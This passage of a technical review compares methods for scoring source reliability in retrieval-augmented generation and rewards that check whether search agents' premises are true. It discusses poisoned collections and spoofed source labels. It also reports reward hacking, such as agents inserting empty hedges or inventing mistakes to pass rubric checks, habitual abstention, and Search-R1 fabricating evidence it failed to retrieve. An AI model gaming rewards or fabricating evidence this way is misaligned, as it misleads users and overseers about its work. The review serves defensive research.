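The simplest alternative is for developers to set the scores by hand. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave peer-reviewed work a reliability of 0.95, government pages 0.90, blogs 0.50 and AI-generated text 0.30. Their program multiplies each document's similarity to the query by this number:

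ranking score = similarity × reliability of the source type

A government page with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.54, ahead of an AI-generated page with a similarity of 0.9, which scores 0.27.

A test of the method used ten health queries and 120 documents, ten of which were deliberately misleading. The share of relevant documents in the top five results rose from 48% to 72%, but a document only had to be on the right topic to count as relevant. The share of misleading documents fell from 32% to 28% (from 16 to 14 of the 50 results), and it rose for two queries.

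Even that small reduction depended on accurate labels, since every misleading document carried a low-reliability source type. If an attacker labelled the AI-generated page as peer-reviewed, its score would rise from 0.27 to 0.855. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon list spoofed labels as a harder test for future work.

Another method scores sources by how often they agree. In RA-RAG, a system from Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, each source first answers a set of test questions separately. The system takes a vote on each question and calculates *w*, the share of a source's answers that match the winners. It then gives the source a new voting weight and repeats the process until the weights settle:

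weight = number of sources × *w* − 1

With four sources, one that matches 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.6, and one that matches 40% of the time gets 0.6. The 90% source can therefore outvote three 40% sources, whose weights add up to 1.8.

The researchers report that this method consistently beat the others they tested when sources differed in reliability. It needs no human fact-checkers, but it is vulnerable to sources copying each other. Suppose three of five sites copy the same false text and the other two are right. The three win the first vote, so their weights rise and the two accurate sites count for even less in the next round.

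### Scoring claims from memory

ReliableRAG scores individual claims instead of whole sources. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, have a language model break each document into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. Another model considers whether the subject and object exist and whether the relation between them is plausible, then gives the statement a credibility score from 0 to 10. The system combines this with relevance to the question:

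reliability = 0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × credibility

The system then links the best statements into a chain of reasoning. This lets it keep true statements from a document that also contains a false one.

The researchers added one false document to each question and counted how often the final answer exactly matched the answer key. The table shows results for Llama3-8B on three sets of questions that require several facts. In the last row, the researchers supplied the correct credibility scores themselves.

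| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Leave out documents the model rates low | 38.6% | 23.4% | 15.3% |
| ReliableRAG with the model's scores | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| ReliableRAG with correct scores | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary retrieval came from rating credibility at all. Beyond that, correct scores helped more than a better way of using them. ReliableRAG gained 1.7 to 6.5 points over leaving out low-rated documents, and correct scores added another 9.6 to 15.5 points.

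The model's ratings depend on what it learned in training. It may recognise a false statement about Albert Einstein's Nobel Prize, but it probably can't tell whether a small library opens on Sundays. Hwang and colleagues object to this general approach because retrieval is meant to supply information the model lacks.

### Gathering evidence for and against

Before judging a claim, Tree of Evidence (ToE) searches for more material in sources such as Wikipedia, fact-checking sites and social media. It runs separate searches for support and for counter-evidence. A language model records whether each document supports the claim and how credible the document is. A small neural network turns these records into one score for whether the claim is true and another for how strongly the evidence supports that judgment. The network learned both scores from a judge model, so any biases in that model can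 carry over.

Wang and colleagues tested ToE on false political statements that they had made more persuasive or supported with planted passages. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as its main model, ToE classified 64% correctly, compared with 40% for the best rival. With the smaller gpt-oss-20b, it led by only 54% to 52%. Because all the statements were false, a system that rejected everything would have scored 100%. On three ordinary test sets, ToE did better than its rivals on all three with DeepSeek but on only one with gpt-oss-20b. One of these sets came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site that ToE can search, so ToE may sometimes have found the published verdict.

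The separate search for counter-evidence seems useful. When the researchers removed it in a small test, accuracy fell from 75% to 50% on false claims and from 91.6% to 83.3% on true claims.

### A debate about the page

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, estimate the reliability of a retrieved passage through a debate between copies of one model. In their system, SR-DCR, a defender reads the passage and argues for the passage's answer. A critic, which sees only the question, argues for the answer the model gives from memory. After several rounds, a judge decides whether the passage is reasonable.

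The system also measures the model's confidence in its answer from memory, using the probabilities the model gives to the words of that answer. It then follows a fixed rule:

- If the judge finds the passage reasonable, use the passage's answer.
- If the judge rejects the passage and confidence is at least 0.90, use the answer from memory.
- Otherwise, abstain.

The researchers tested this on 600 questions, half with true passages and half with passages containing a changed fact. The table compares SR-DCR to a prompt containing the passage and four examples.

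| Model | True passages: prompting | True passages: SR-DCR | False passages: prompting | False passages: SR-DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 94.7% | 42.3% | 54.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 99.7% | 95.3% | 16.3% | 49.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 43.0% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 98.7% | 95.0% | 9.7% | 28.4% |

SR-DCR lowered accuracy somewhat on true passages and raised it on false ones, so its value depends on how common false passages are. From these figures, it raises overall accuracy for Claude Haiku 3.5 if more than about 11% of passages are false. The threshold is about 28% for GPT-4o and 61% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Newer models than these would have different thresholds. The calculation also treats an abstention as no better than a wrong answer, which is too harsh when errors are harmful.

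In a related method without the confidence check, longer debates made the judge more likely to accept a passage, whether or not it was true. Between one round and five, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 70% to 96% on true passages but fell from 57.3% to 45.3% on false ones.

Debate is least likely to help with facts the model doesn't know. With prompting alone, models followed the false passage more than 70% of the time on questions about such facts, even when the changed fact was far from the truth. The critic in SR-DCR has little basis for challenging the passage in these cases, because it depends on the same memory. The system can still abstain, but only if the judge rejects the passage.

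The table below summarises the five systems. The last column is partly inference from their designs.

| System | Where the reliability score comes from | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Source-aware reranking | Values developers set for each source type | A false label |
| RA-RAG | Agreement among sources | Copied errors |
| ReliableRAG | A language model's knowledge | New or obscure facts |
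| ToE | A network trained on a judge model's scores | Errors the judge shares |
| SR-DCR | Debate and the model's confidence | Facts the model doesn't know |

None of these scores has been shown to be a true value of *r*, so an agent shouldn't put one straight into the witness formula. Developers would first need to check that sources with a score of 0.6, for example, are reliable about 60% of the time.

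### When to answer, search or abstain

A probability doesn't determine what the agent should do, because that also depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, an abstention is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs *L*. An agent that believes its answer with probability *P* should prefer answering to abstaining when

*P* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

If a wasted trip to the library is three times as bad as a right answer is good, the agent should answer only if its probability of being right is above 0.75. One page listing Sunday hours leaves that probability at 0.5, so the agent shouldn't answer yet. If a wasted trip is only half as bad as a right answer is good, the threshold is 0.33 and one page is enough.

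Another search is worthwhile if it could change what the agent does and its expected benefit outweighs the time and resources it takes. Suppose the agent gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, *L* is 3, and a second page with *r* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5 will state whether the library opens on Sundays. If the page is independent, the agent will end up 80% sure of whichever answer the page gives. Giving that answer then has an expected value of 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2.

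| Second page | Chance it agrees with the first | Probability of Sunday opening if it agrees | Value of reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 50% chance of being a copy | 75% | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Certain to be a copy | 100% | 0.5 | 0.00 |

In the middle row, agreement isn't enough to justify an answer. The search helps only if the second page disagrees with the first, which shows that it isn't a copy. When copying is common, an agent should therefore look for a source that could contradict the first page, such as the library's own booking system, instead of collecting more pages that agree.

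If ToE's evidence score is below 0.7, it splits the claim into narrower ones and keeps searching. It can stop when that score is above 0.7 and the probability that the claim is true is above 0.7 or below 0.3. If it reaches its search limit with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, it reports that the claim is uncertain. Keeping the evidence score separate from the probability is sensible, because a probability of 0.5 can mean that the agent has found almost nothing or that good sources conflict. If it has found little, it should search more widely. If good sources conflict, it should look for an explanation, such as a café changing its hours between the sources' dates. But ToE uses the same thresholds for every claim, and a medical question should need stronger evidence than one about a café.

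Many models rarely abstain when they should. Schuster and colleagues repeated their experiment with "Can't be answered" as a third option. The two tables were equally plausible, so without sources the models had no basis for choosing between them. The three OLMo-2 models still gave that option an average probability of 1% or less, and the highest reported figure for Qwen2.5 models was 59.4%. Adding sources made little difference for most models.

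An agent that has run out of useful searches can still give a qualified answer. For example, it can report that one page lists Sunday hours and that it found no independent confirmation, and recommend phoning before making the trip.

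## Rewards that check whether premises are true

A judge model that sees only the agent's context can't distinguish a true page from a false one. The reward can depend on whether the page is true only if someone adds information that the agent's context lacks.

### Where the outside information comes from

Developers have five main ways to add it.

| Source of truth | How it works | Main weakness |
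|---|---|---|
| Answer key | A program compares the agent's answer with a stored one. | The key may be out of date, and a right answer can rest on a false step. |
| Human fact-checkers | People look up statements and label them true or false. | Labels are slow and expensive to produce. |
| The judge's own knowledge | A judge model relies on what it learned in training. | It lacks new and obscure facts. |
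| Further search | A program retrieves more documents to check each claim. | Those documents may contain the same error. |
| Planted falsehoods | Trainers insert false statements, so they know which ones are false. | Real falsehoods may look different. |

Checking an answer against a key can miss a false step in the reasoning. In an example from *SOAR* (2026), Search-R1 made up evidence that it had failed to retrieve and still gave the right answer.

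A reward can also check premises through further search, without an answer key. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tests one such reward, VeriScore, in which a language model extracts the checkable claims from a response. A keyword search finds four short passages for each claim, and the model decides whether they support it. This method still compares claims with documents, so it improves on a validity reward only if those documents are more reliable than the agent's own, or at least contain different errors. When agents wrote long research reports from a contaminated collection, a second agent that checked them by searching the same collection missed many false claims.

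*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) examines reliability labels for each source. Such labels are weaker outside information because they describe the publisher rather than the particular claim.

### A reward model trained on checked facts

Ma and colleagues, who distinguished the four combinations of faithful and correct, used human fact-checking to build the Thinking-supervised Reward Model (TRM). Their annotators labelled 93,322 sentences from 8,648 answers, first for faithfulness (whether the sentence matches the documents) and then for correctness (whether it is true), with a short reason for the correctness label. TRM learned to produce a faithfulness score for each sentence, then a reason, then a separate correctness score.

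The researchers first trained TRM to imitate the annotators, then applied GRPO with this reward for each sentence:

reward = *c* + 0.5 × *f*

*c* is the correctness score and *f* is the faithfulness score. The formula trains the reward model, not the agent, so *f* appears to measure whether TRM judged faithfulness accurately. On that reading, TRM receives 1.5 for getting both judgments right and 1 for getting only the correctness judgment right. An agent that later trains with TRM is scored on correctness alone, so it gets no reward for faithfully repeating a false page.

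About 87% of the sentences were correct, so TRM could do well by approving nearly everything. Ma and colleagues therefore added a bonus for catching an incorrect sentence and a penalty for missing one. Without these, TRM was worse at finding incorrect sentences after GRPO than after imitation.

The table compares TRM with simpler reward models. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are incorrect with the share of incorrect sentences that the model flags. The last column shows how often each model identified the worst answer to a question, usually from a set of four.

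| Reward model | F1 on incorrect sentences | Found the worst answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on whole answers | 0.256 | 32.2% |
| Trained on the correctness of each sentence | 0.319 | 34.8% |
| TRM without written reasons | 0.324 | 34.8% |
| TRM after imitation only | 0.338 | 36.4% |
| Full TRM | 0.345 | 36.9% |

Most of the improvement in F1 came from labelling the truth of each sentence instead of each answer. Everything specific to TRM added about 0.025.

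Even the best F1 score, TRM's 0.345, is low. About 12% of the test sentences were incorrect, so flagging every sentence would give an F1 of about 0.22. If TRM's precision and recall were equal, about two-thirds of its warnings would be false alarms, and it would miss about two-thirds of the incorrect sentences.

### What the "1984" example shows

Ma and colleagues motivate their method with the answer that Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949, based on a page that gives 1949 as the year of publication. They attribute the mistake to relying too much on a correct but misleading source. But the page is true, and what fails is the inference:

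- Orwell's publisher released *1984* in 1949.
- So Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949.

A book can appear a year after its author finishes it, so a stricter validity judge could reject this step without any information about Orwell. The judge would need outside information only to supply the right year, 1948.

The claim about China's E-Commerce Law is a better test because the retrieved document was wrong. TRM gave the claim 1 for faithfulness and 0 for correctness, on the grounds that the law does not set a specific ratio for compensation. A judge that checked only validity would have accepted the claim. TRM's only inputs were the question, the documents and the answer, so its correctness score must have relied on what it had learned in training.

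The "1984" example does support another of the researchers' arguments, that an agent can learn the wrong lesson from a bare penalty. An agent that loses credit for "1949" might learn to distrust the page when it should have read it more carefully. An agent that trusts the library's old page has the opposite problem, because it read the page correctly but should have doubted it. TRM's written reasons can distinguish these faults, but the agent's training uses only the scores.

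### Using the reward model to train an agent

Ma and colleagues used TRM to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions from search results. A short answer can be correct but unhelpful, so they added a second reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. The table shows how many answers were correct in every sentence. The test questions were 94 difficult queries from Tencent's search engine and 100 questions from CRUD, a public Chinese question set.

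| Reward | Difficult queries (of 94) | CRUD (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48 | 66 |
| Preference only | 53 | 76 |
| TRM only | 50 | 84 |
| Both | 59 | 86 |

The combined reward raised the CRUD result by 30%, from 66 to 86, but part of that gain came from the preference model. A fairer estimate of TRM's contribution is the gain over preference alone, which was 6 more fully correct answers on the difficult queries and 10 more on CRUD. Used by itself, TRM increased the number of fully correct answers on CRUD but lowered the average share of correct sentences from 90.8% to 89.5%.

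GPT-4.1 judged these answers, and for the difficult queries the researchers told it where earlier answers had gone wrong. The test sets are small, and the results don't separate errors in the documents from errors in reading them. The results suggest that a reward for truth can improve answers, but they don't show how much it helps when pages contain false claims.

### Learning from true and false hints

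Trainers who plant a false statement already know that it is false. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOPE, a method that uses this knowledge to train models to reject bad context without also rejecting good context.

Each test question had four versions, with no hint, a misleading hint, a correct hint or an irrelevant remark. One question asks for the fuel cost of a round trip to a town 200 km away, in a car that uses 6 litres per 100 km, at $2 a litre. The answer is $48. In the misleading version, the hint is an official answer key that gives $24, the cost of going one way.

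For training, SCOPE uses a separate set of questions and works as follows:

1. The model answers each question with no hint and with the misleading hint.
2. The researchers keep questions where the misleading hint produces a wrong answer and the same model can also produce a right one, nearly always its answer without a hint in Qwen3-4B's case.
3. They pair the full right response with the full wrong response.
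4. They attach this pair to all four versions of the question and use direct preference optimization to make the right response more likely in each.

The misleading version trains the model to reject 24, while the correct version trains it to keep preferring 48 when the answer key gives 48, so it can't succeed by contradicting every hint. For Qwen3-4B, the procedure yielded 1,393 questions and 5,572 training examples, divided equally among the four versions.

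A model that ignored all hints and did its own arithmetic would also satisfy every pair. The training therefore doesn't force a model to learn which sources to trust, and only testing can show whether it still uses good hints.

The researchers measure susceptibility with a score called SC2W, for "correct to wrong":

SC2W = questions right without a hint but wrong with a misleading one / questions right without a hint

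Qwen3-4B answered 945 of 1,000 test questions correctly without a hint. Adding a misleading hint caused it to get 331 of those 945 wrong, an SC2W of 35.0%. SCOPE reduced this to 16.3%. The other columns show accuracy, so readers can check whether a method protects the model by making it reject everything.

| Qwen3-4B | No hint | Misleading hint | Correct hint | Irrelevant remark | SC2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
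| Original model | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 92.6% | 35.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 94.0% | 18.3% |
| Imitating the right responses | 93.4% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 92.8% | 17.4% |
| Preference training on misleading hints only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 92.5% | 19.1% |
| SCOPE | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 94.3% | 16.3% |

A simple warning achieved most of the reduction without any training. SCOPE's advantage on SC2W is small and close to the measurement uncertainty. Its clearer benefit is that accuracy didn't fall in any of the other conditions, whereas each alternative lost some accuracy when the hints were correct.

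The balance mattered more for Llama-3.2-3B. Training on misleading hints alone lowered its accuracy with a correct hint from 78.5% to 56.4%, below the 70.9% it scored with no hint. It had apparently learned to go against hints even when they were correct. With SCOPE, it scored 80.0% with a correct hint and 72.0% without one, so it still used correct hints.

SC2W counts only questions that a model can answer on its own. That suits the fuel problem, where the model can check the answer key against its own working. But an agent that needs a web page to find out when a library closes has no earlier answer to check the page against. Hints presented as retrieved documents also remained persuasive after SCOPE, although their SC2W fell from 52.0% to 24.7%. Even GPT-5.5, whose overall SC2W was 10.5%, scored 25.5% on such hints.

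### Planting false copies in a search collection

A search agent can look for a better source when it can't work out the answer. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained agents to do this by altering a collection of Wikipedia passages. The researchers knew which passage, called the primary source, stated the answer to each question.

| Change to the collection | Answer that earns the reward |
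|---|---|
| Add paraphrases of the primary source | The original answer |
| Add short texts that repeat the true answer | The original answer |
| Add short texts that repeat a false answer | The original answer |
| Rewrite the primary source to give another answer | The new answer |
| Remove the primary source | "Abstain" |

The true and false short texts have the same wording except for the answer. An agent can't identify the false ones by their style or number, so it has to find the primary source.

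The study also shows that training with a reward for right answers can make a search agent more credulous. Eight false copies made Qwen2.5-7B switch to the false answer on 58.8% of the questions it had answered correctly without them. After the researchers trained it with an exact-match reward, this rose to 67.7%, and the share of questions on which it abstained when the primary source was missing fell from 49.2% to 1.4%. Exact match gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same score, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. The experiment didn't include a validity reward.

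EchoSpec's own reward gives 1 for a right answer if the agent has retrieved the primary source, 0.25 for a right answer if it hasn't, and 1 for abstaining when the source is missing. Abstaining on an answerable question earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −0.1. The agent also gets a bonus of up to 0.45 for retrieving the primary source and the articles that lead to it.

Ordinary GRPO would undo part of this design. Suppose eight attempts at an answerable question all fail, with two abstaining and six giving wrong answers. The mean reward is −0.075 and the standard deviation is about 0.043, so each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 10 would not change these advantages, because the mean and standard deviation would grow in proportion. In such a group, developers can't use the size of the penalty to reflect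 how bad a wrong answer is. In tests with ordinary GRPO, agents soon abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions. Yang and colleagues fixed this by leaving out the division by the standard deviation.

They also began by showing the agent successful searches from a larger model that had hints about which articles to find. With these examples and the full reward, the agent switched to the false answer on 28.9% of questions when there were eight false copies. It retrieved the primary source in 25.8% of attempts, compared with 7.1% for the original model. Reinforcement learning without the examples left the switching rate at 69.4%, probably because the agent rarely searched past the copies, so it had little good behaviour to reinforce. Removing the retrieval bonus, or giving full credit for right answers without the source, made little difference to the switching rate.

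The trained agent was still far from reliable. With eight false copies, it answered only 16.7% of all questions correctly, up from 5.5%. It abstained on 37.6% of questions when the primary source was missing, but also on 27.8% when that source was available.

In this training, whatever the primary source states counts as true, even after the trainers rewrite that source. An agent can therefore learn to prefer a library's own website to directories that copy one another, but a false notice on that website would still mislead the agent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the live web also contains compromised sources, which their tests don't cover.

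### Scoring a search by its effect on the answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, use the answer key to score individual searches. After each search, the model writes a provisional answer based on everything it has found so far. A program compares this answer with the key, and the search earns a reward for the change:

reward for a search = 0.5 × (score after the search − score before it)

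The table applies this formula to a library that closes at four.

| Search | Answer before | Answer after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the current page first | None | "Four" | +0.5 |
| Finds the old page after the current one | "Four" | "Six" | −0.5 |
| Finds the old page first | None | "Six" | 0 |

A search that makes the answer worse earns negative credit, even if the agent accurately read an outdated page. A validity reward wouldn't penalize that search. But when the agent had no answer before searching, believing a false page earns the same as finding nothing. The score also applies to the whole search, so the agent may learn to avoid the query rather than check the page's date.

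OASES reached an average F1 of 50.0 across five sets of questions, compared with 45.9 for the best competing method. Removing the search scores lowered F1 by 1.1 to 3.1 points on the three sets where Zhang and colleagues tested this. The agents searched Wikipedia, which had no planted errors, so these gains mainly reflect better searching.

### Scoring the appraisal of evidence

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains medical agents to appraise evidence before applying it. It uses 15 yes-or-no tests, developed with clinicians and based on the five stages of evidence-based medicine: ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient and assess the conclusion. A judge model applies the relevant tests to each step, and a separate reward depends on the final answer.

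The three appraisal tests check whether claims match the passages they cite, whether the agent points out conflicts between passages, and whether it admits that a search didn't answer its question. A judge can apply all three using only the retrieved text, and none requires a passage to be true. The check on truth comes from the answer key, with help from a selected collection of medical sources. Pointing out conflicts can still expose a false passage if the agent has also found a true one.

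Across seven medical benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model with search but no further training answered 52.5% of questions correctly. A reward for right answers raised this to 56.5%, and FaithMed raised it to 61.2%. The appraisal score also rose, from 26.1 to 48.5 out of 100, but the gain in accuracy is better evidence that the training helped, because the appraisal score came from the same tests that supplied the reward.

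### Scoring a search by the model's confidence

In *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, Sun, Wu and Mao (2026) reward searches that make the model's conclusions more reliable, as estimated from the model's own word probabilities. Before training, they had the model write 32 short conclusions at each of 50,000 points where it would search, and fitted a curve relating how predictable the words were under the model to how often the conclusions were right.

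During training, the program has the model write new conclusions with and without the passages from a search. It uses the curve to estimate the reliability of each set:

search score = estimated reliability with the passages − estimated reliability without them

When the agent proceeds without searching, the program instead compares its estimated reliability with a fixed reference. The average score has a weight of 0.2, a right answer 0.8, and correct formatting 0.2.

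Suppose reading the library page raises the estimate from 0.3 to 0.9. The search scores 0.6 whether the page is right or wrong. The curve may be unreliable here, because the researchers fitted it to conclusions written without the new passages. A model that copies "six" from a page will give that word a high probability even if the page is out of date.

On Wikipedia, larger increases in estimated reliability went with larger gains in accuracy, as expected when most pages are true. The method averaged 69.3% across seven sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the best competing method, while making 6.8% fewer searches. It seems useful for deciding when to search, but it cannot recognise a convincing falsehood, so the answer key is still needed to establish what is true.

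### Cost, and tasks without answer keys

The methods differ most on open-ended work, such as a research report, where no answer key exists.

| Method | Signal available without an answer key | Main added cost |
|---|---|---|
| TRM | Correctness scores from the trained reward model | Fact-checking 93,322 sentences |
| SCOPE | None, though its lessons may carry over | Preparing and answering matched versions of each question |
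| EchoSpec | None, though its lessons may carry over | Finding each primary source and altering the collection |
| OASES | None | An extra answer after each search |
| FaithMed | Scores for appraisal, but not for truth | A judge model's review of every step |
| Reliability reward | The model's confidence | 14.6% more time per training step than its closest rival |

Only TRM directly judges truth on such tasks, and it also takes the most compute to train. Its reinforcement learning took about 24 hours on 128 GPUs, and training the agent took up to 72 more hours on the same number. Most SCOPE runs took about three hours on eight GPUs, and FaithMed took about 32 hours on four. The difference is partly due to model size, since TRM and its agent each had 32 billion parameters and the other two methods used models with at most 4 billion.

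Planting falsehoods takes less work, but the trainers need questions with known answers. Some evidence suggests that what models learn this way carries over to new problems and tools. SCOPE raised Qwen3-4B's score from 84.0% to 87.3% on GSM-Plus, a set of altered mathematics problems the model hadn't trained on. EchoSpec's agents also resisted false copies when they used unfamiliar search engines. Both tests used questions with short answers, so it is unclear whether the same training would help an agent write a reliable report.

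### Displaying doubt without checking

A reward for careful reasoning can teach an agent to write sentences that merely sound careful. One of FaithMed's tests for the assessment stage checks whether the agent expresses uncertainty when the evidence is weak, and a single explicit hedge is enough to pass. The library agent could write "This page may be out of date" and still answer "six". Another test requires the agent to name a tempting answer, identify evidence against it and switch to a better one. An agent that had the right answer from the start could pass by inventing a mistake and correcting it.

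Zhang and colleagues don't report that their agents did this, but they acknowledge that models may learn to satisfy the tests without eliminating unsupported claims. In the earlier experiments with faulty tools, agents sometimes expressed doubt about a result and then used it.

Judge models can make the problem worse by passing responses that don't fully meet the requirements. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified cases in which a judge had wrongly passed a response. In 36.0% of them, the response met only part of the requirement. In another 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something implied when the test required an explicit statement. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as a stronger judge, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both.

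An agent might also inflate its confidence scores by padding its conclusions with predictable phrases, because the reliability reward averages uncertainty over all the words in a conclusion. Sun, Wu and Mao don't report this behaviour, but it would be worth testing for.

A model can also learn to abstain out of habit, which keeps false claims out of its answers but doesn't teach it to check anything. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which training with an outcome reward led a model to answer "Unknown" to every question in one of two deduction tasks.

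It is harder for an agent to earn credit with words alone if the reward depends on its actions. In EchoSpec, a program checks whether the primary source is among the retrieved passages, so writing a hedge earns nothing. An agent could still retrieve the source and ignore it, so the reward also depends on the answer. Similarly, a developer could give the library agent credit for doubting the old page only if the agent then looks for current hours on the library's own site.

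## Source-trust labels in training

An answer key can make a reward depend on the truth, but most questions an agent gets in deployment have no answer key. Rating sources seems like an easier substitute. Someone labels each website HIGH, MEDIUM or LOW for reliability, and training rewards the agent for relying on the well-rated ones.

Outside ratings are useful partly because models have little basis for judging sources on their own. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, points out that language models learn from text without a record of its source, so they mostly have to tell sources apart by superficial style. In a small experiment described in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model rated the trustworthiness of its documents before rewriting its answers to TruthfulQA, and its score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

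A source-trust label could affect several things an agent does. If a page labeled LOW lists Sunday hours for the library, the agent could change its answer, state lower confidence, or search again. Before rewarding any of these responses, a developer has to decide which ones the label should affect.

### Contracts for using a label

*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, by Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), proposes what it calls a contract for models that check claims against retrieved evidence. The content of the evidence decides the verdict ("supported", "refuted" or "not enough information"). Source-trust labels may change only the model's stated confidence and its decision to ask for more search.

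The researchers give two reasons for keeping the verdict fixed. First, the label is not part of the text, so it can be wrong or outdated, or an attacker may have changed it. Second, they argue that a fixed verdict loses no information, because the model can already express doubt through its confidence and its search requests.

That second reason holds only if someone uses the confidence score. If a website publishes only the verdicts, readers don't see the doubt. If a program acts only on verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.7, a label that lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.4 has the same effect as one that changes the verdict to "not enough information".

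Under a different contract, a model would abstain whenever all its evidence comes from low-rated sources. Su, Yang and Zhang consider this defensible for a system that passes abstentions to human fact-checkers. Under another, the model would use the ratings to decide between conflicting reports. The table applies each contract to the claim that the library opens on Sundays.

| Contract | Only a LOW page addresses the claim, and supports it | A HIGH page supports the claim and a LOW page denies it |
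|---|---|---|
| Content decides | "Supported", with low confidence and a request for more search | The same verdict as if the labels were reversed |
| Abstain on low trust | "Not enough information" | No rule, since one source is rated HIGH |
| Weigh by reliability | Weak support | "Supported" |

### When two sources flatly disagree

The content contract works least well when sources directly contradict each other. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that Paul Pogba quit international football over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. A Google search returned conflicting reports from the BBC and Mehr News Agency. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, flags Mehr as untrustworthy.

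If two such reports are equally clear and detailed, their text gives no reason to prefer either. The content contract requires the same verdict when the labels are swapped, so the only defensible verdict is "not enough information", even though most people would believe the BBC report.

Probability theory also supports changing the verdict when the sources' reliabilities are swapped. Suppose a library is equally likely to be open or closed on Sundays, a source with a reliability of 0.9 reports that it is open, and a source with a reliability of 0.3 reports that it is closed. In the witness model, where unreliable sources answer at random, the probability that the library is open is 0.91. If the two reliabilities are swapped, the probability is 0.09. If a model kept the verdict "supported" and lowered its confidence to 0.09, its output would mean that the claim is probably false.

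An accurate label should therefore be able to change the verdict when sources conflict. The content contract makes more sense when sources agree, because lowering all their ratings weakens the case for their conclusion without supporting the opposite one.

The benefit of weighing sources by reliability depends on how the program uses the ratings. Ge and colleagues tested three models on 611 claims for which GPT-4 had found both supporting and refuting pages. The table shows the models' accuracy with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check.

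| Use of the ratings | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Remove low-rated sources | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Rank passages partly by rating | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Show each source's background to the model | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

Showing the model the background helped a little. Ranking by rating hurt, which the researchers explain by noting that a credible source may not contain the most relevant evidence. None of these scores is impressive, since a program that rejected every claim would score 79.5% (486 of the 611 claims were false).

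Training can make a model follow ratings more closely. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, trained models to take account of a credibility level attached to each document. Their test set calculated the level, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), as follows:

credibility = the lower of (relevance − penalty for age, with a minimum of 1) and source reliability

A highly relevant page that is slightly out of date gets a 2, but only a 1 if its source is unreliable. On news questions where three-quarters of the documents were fake, Mistral-7B answered 31.5% correctly with the ratings in its prompt, while a version trained to use them answered 61.3% correctly. However, Pan and colleagues had rated every fake article's source low and every real article's source high, so this result shows the benefit of following ratings that are always right.

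Schuster and colleagues also fine-tuned models to strengthen their source preferences, so that a repeated claim from a weak source was less likely to outweigh a claim from a better source. The training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences.

A reward can also include this kind of weighing. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* describes CSEG, which puts an answer through up to six checks. The last check, used when sources conflict, considers how recent each source is and ranks official regulatory documents first, followed by independent research institutions, credible media, company communications and personal blogs. An agent can pass by following the better source and explaining why, or by saying that it can't settle the conflict and naming the missing evidence.

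CSEG gives each answer a label from 1 to 7, based on the first check it fails, and converts it to a reward:

reward = (label − 1) / 6

An answer that describes a conflict properly but trusts the wrong side scores 6 and receives a reward of 0.83, while one that passes every check scores 7 and receives a reward of 1. Judging authority correctly therefore accounts for only a sixth of the reward. Training Qwen3-8B on this reward alone doubled the share of answers with full marks, from 4.9% to 9.8%. The experiment didn't measure whether the answers became more accurate. The paper describes its authority labels as "operational rather than universal".

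### Exchanging labels while the text stays fixed

Su, Yang and Zhang built a test called TRUSTSWAP to find out which of a model's outputs change with source-trust labels. The model checks a claim against evidence from sources labelled HIGH or LOW, then checks it again after the researchers swap the labels. The text and source names stay the same, and the model always chooses its most probable next word, so any difference in its output comes from the labels.

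The test has 1,584 claims: 984 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, 400 from CONFACT (Ge et al.), and 200 scientific claims from SciFact. The researchers used two prompts, one that only explained the labels and another that stated the contract, which gives six settings.

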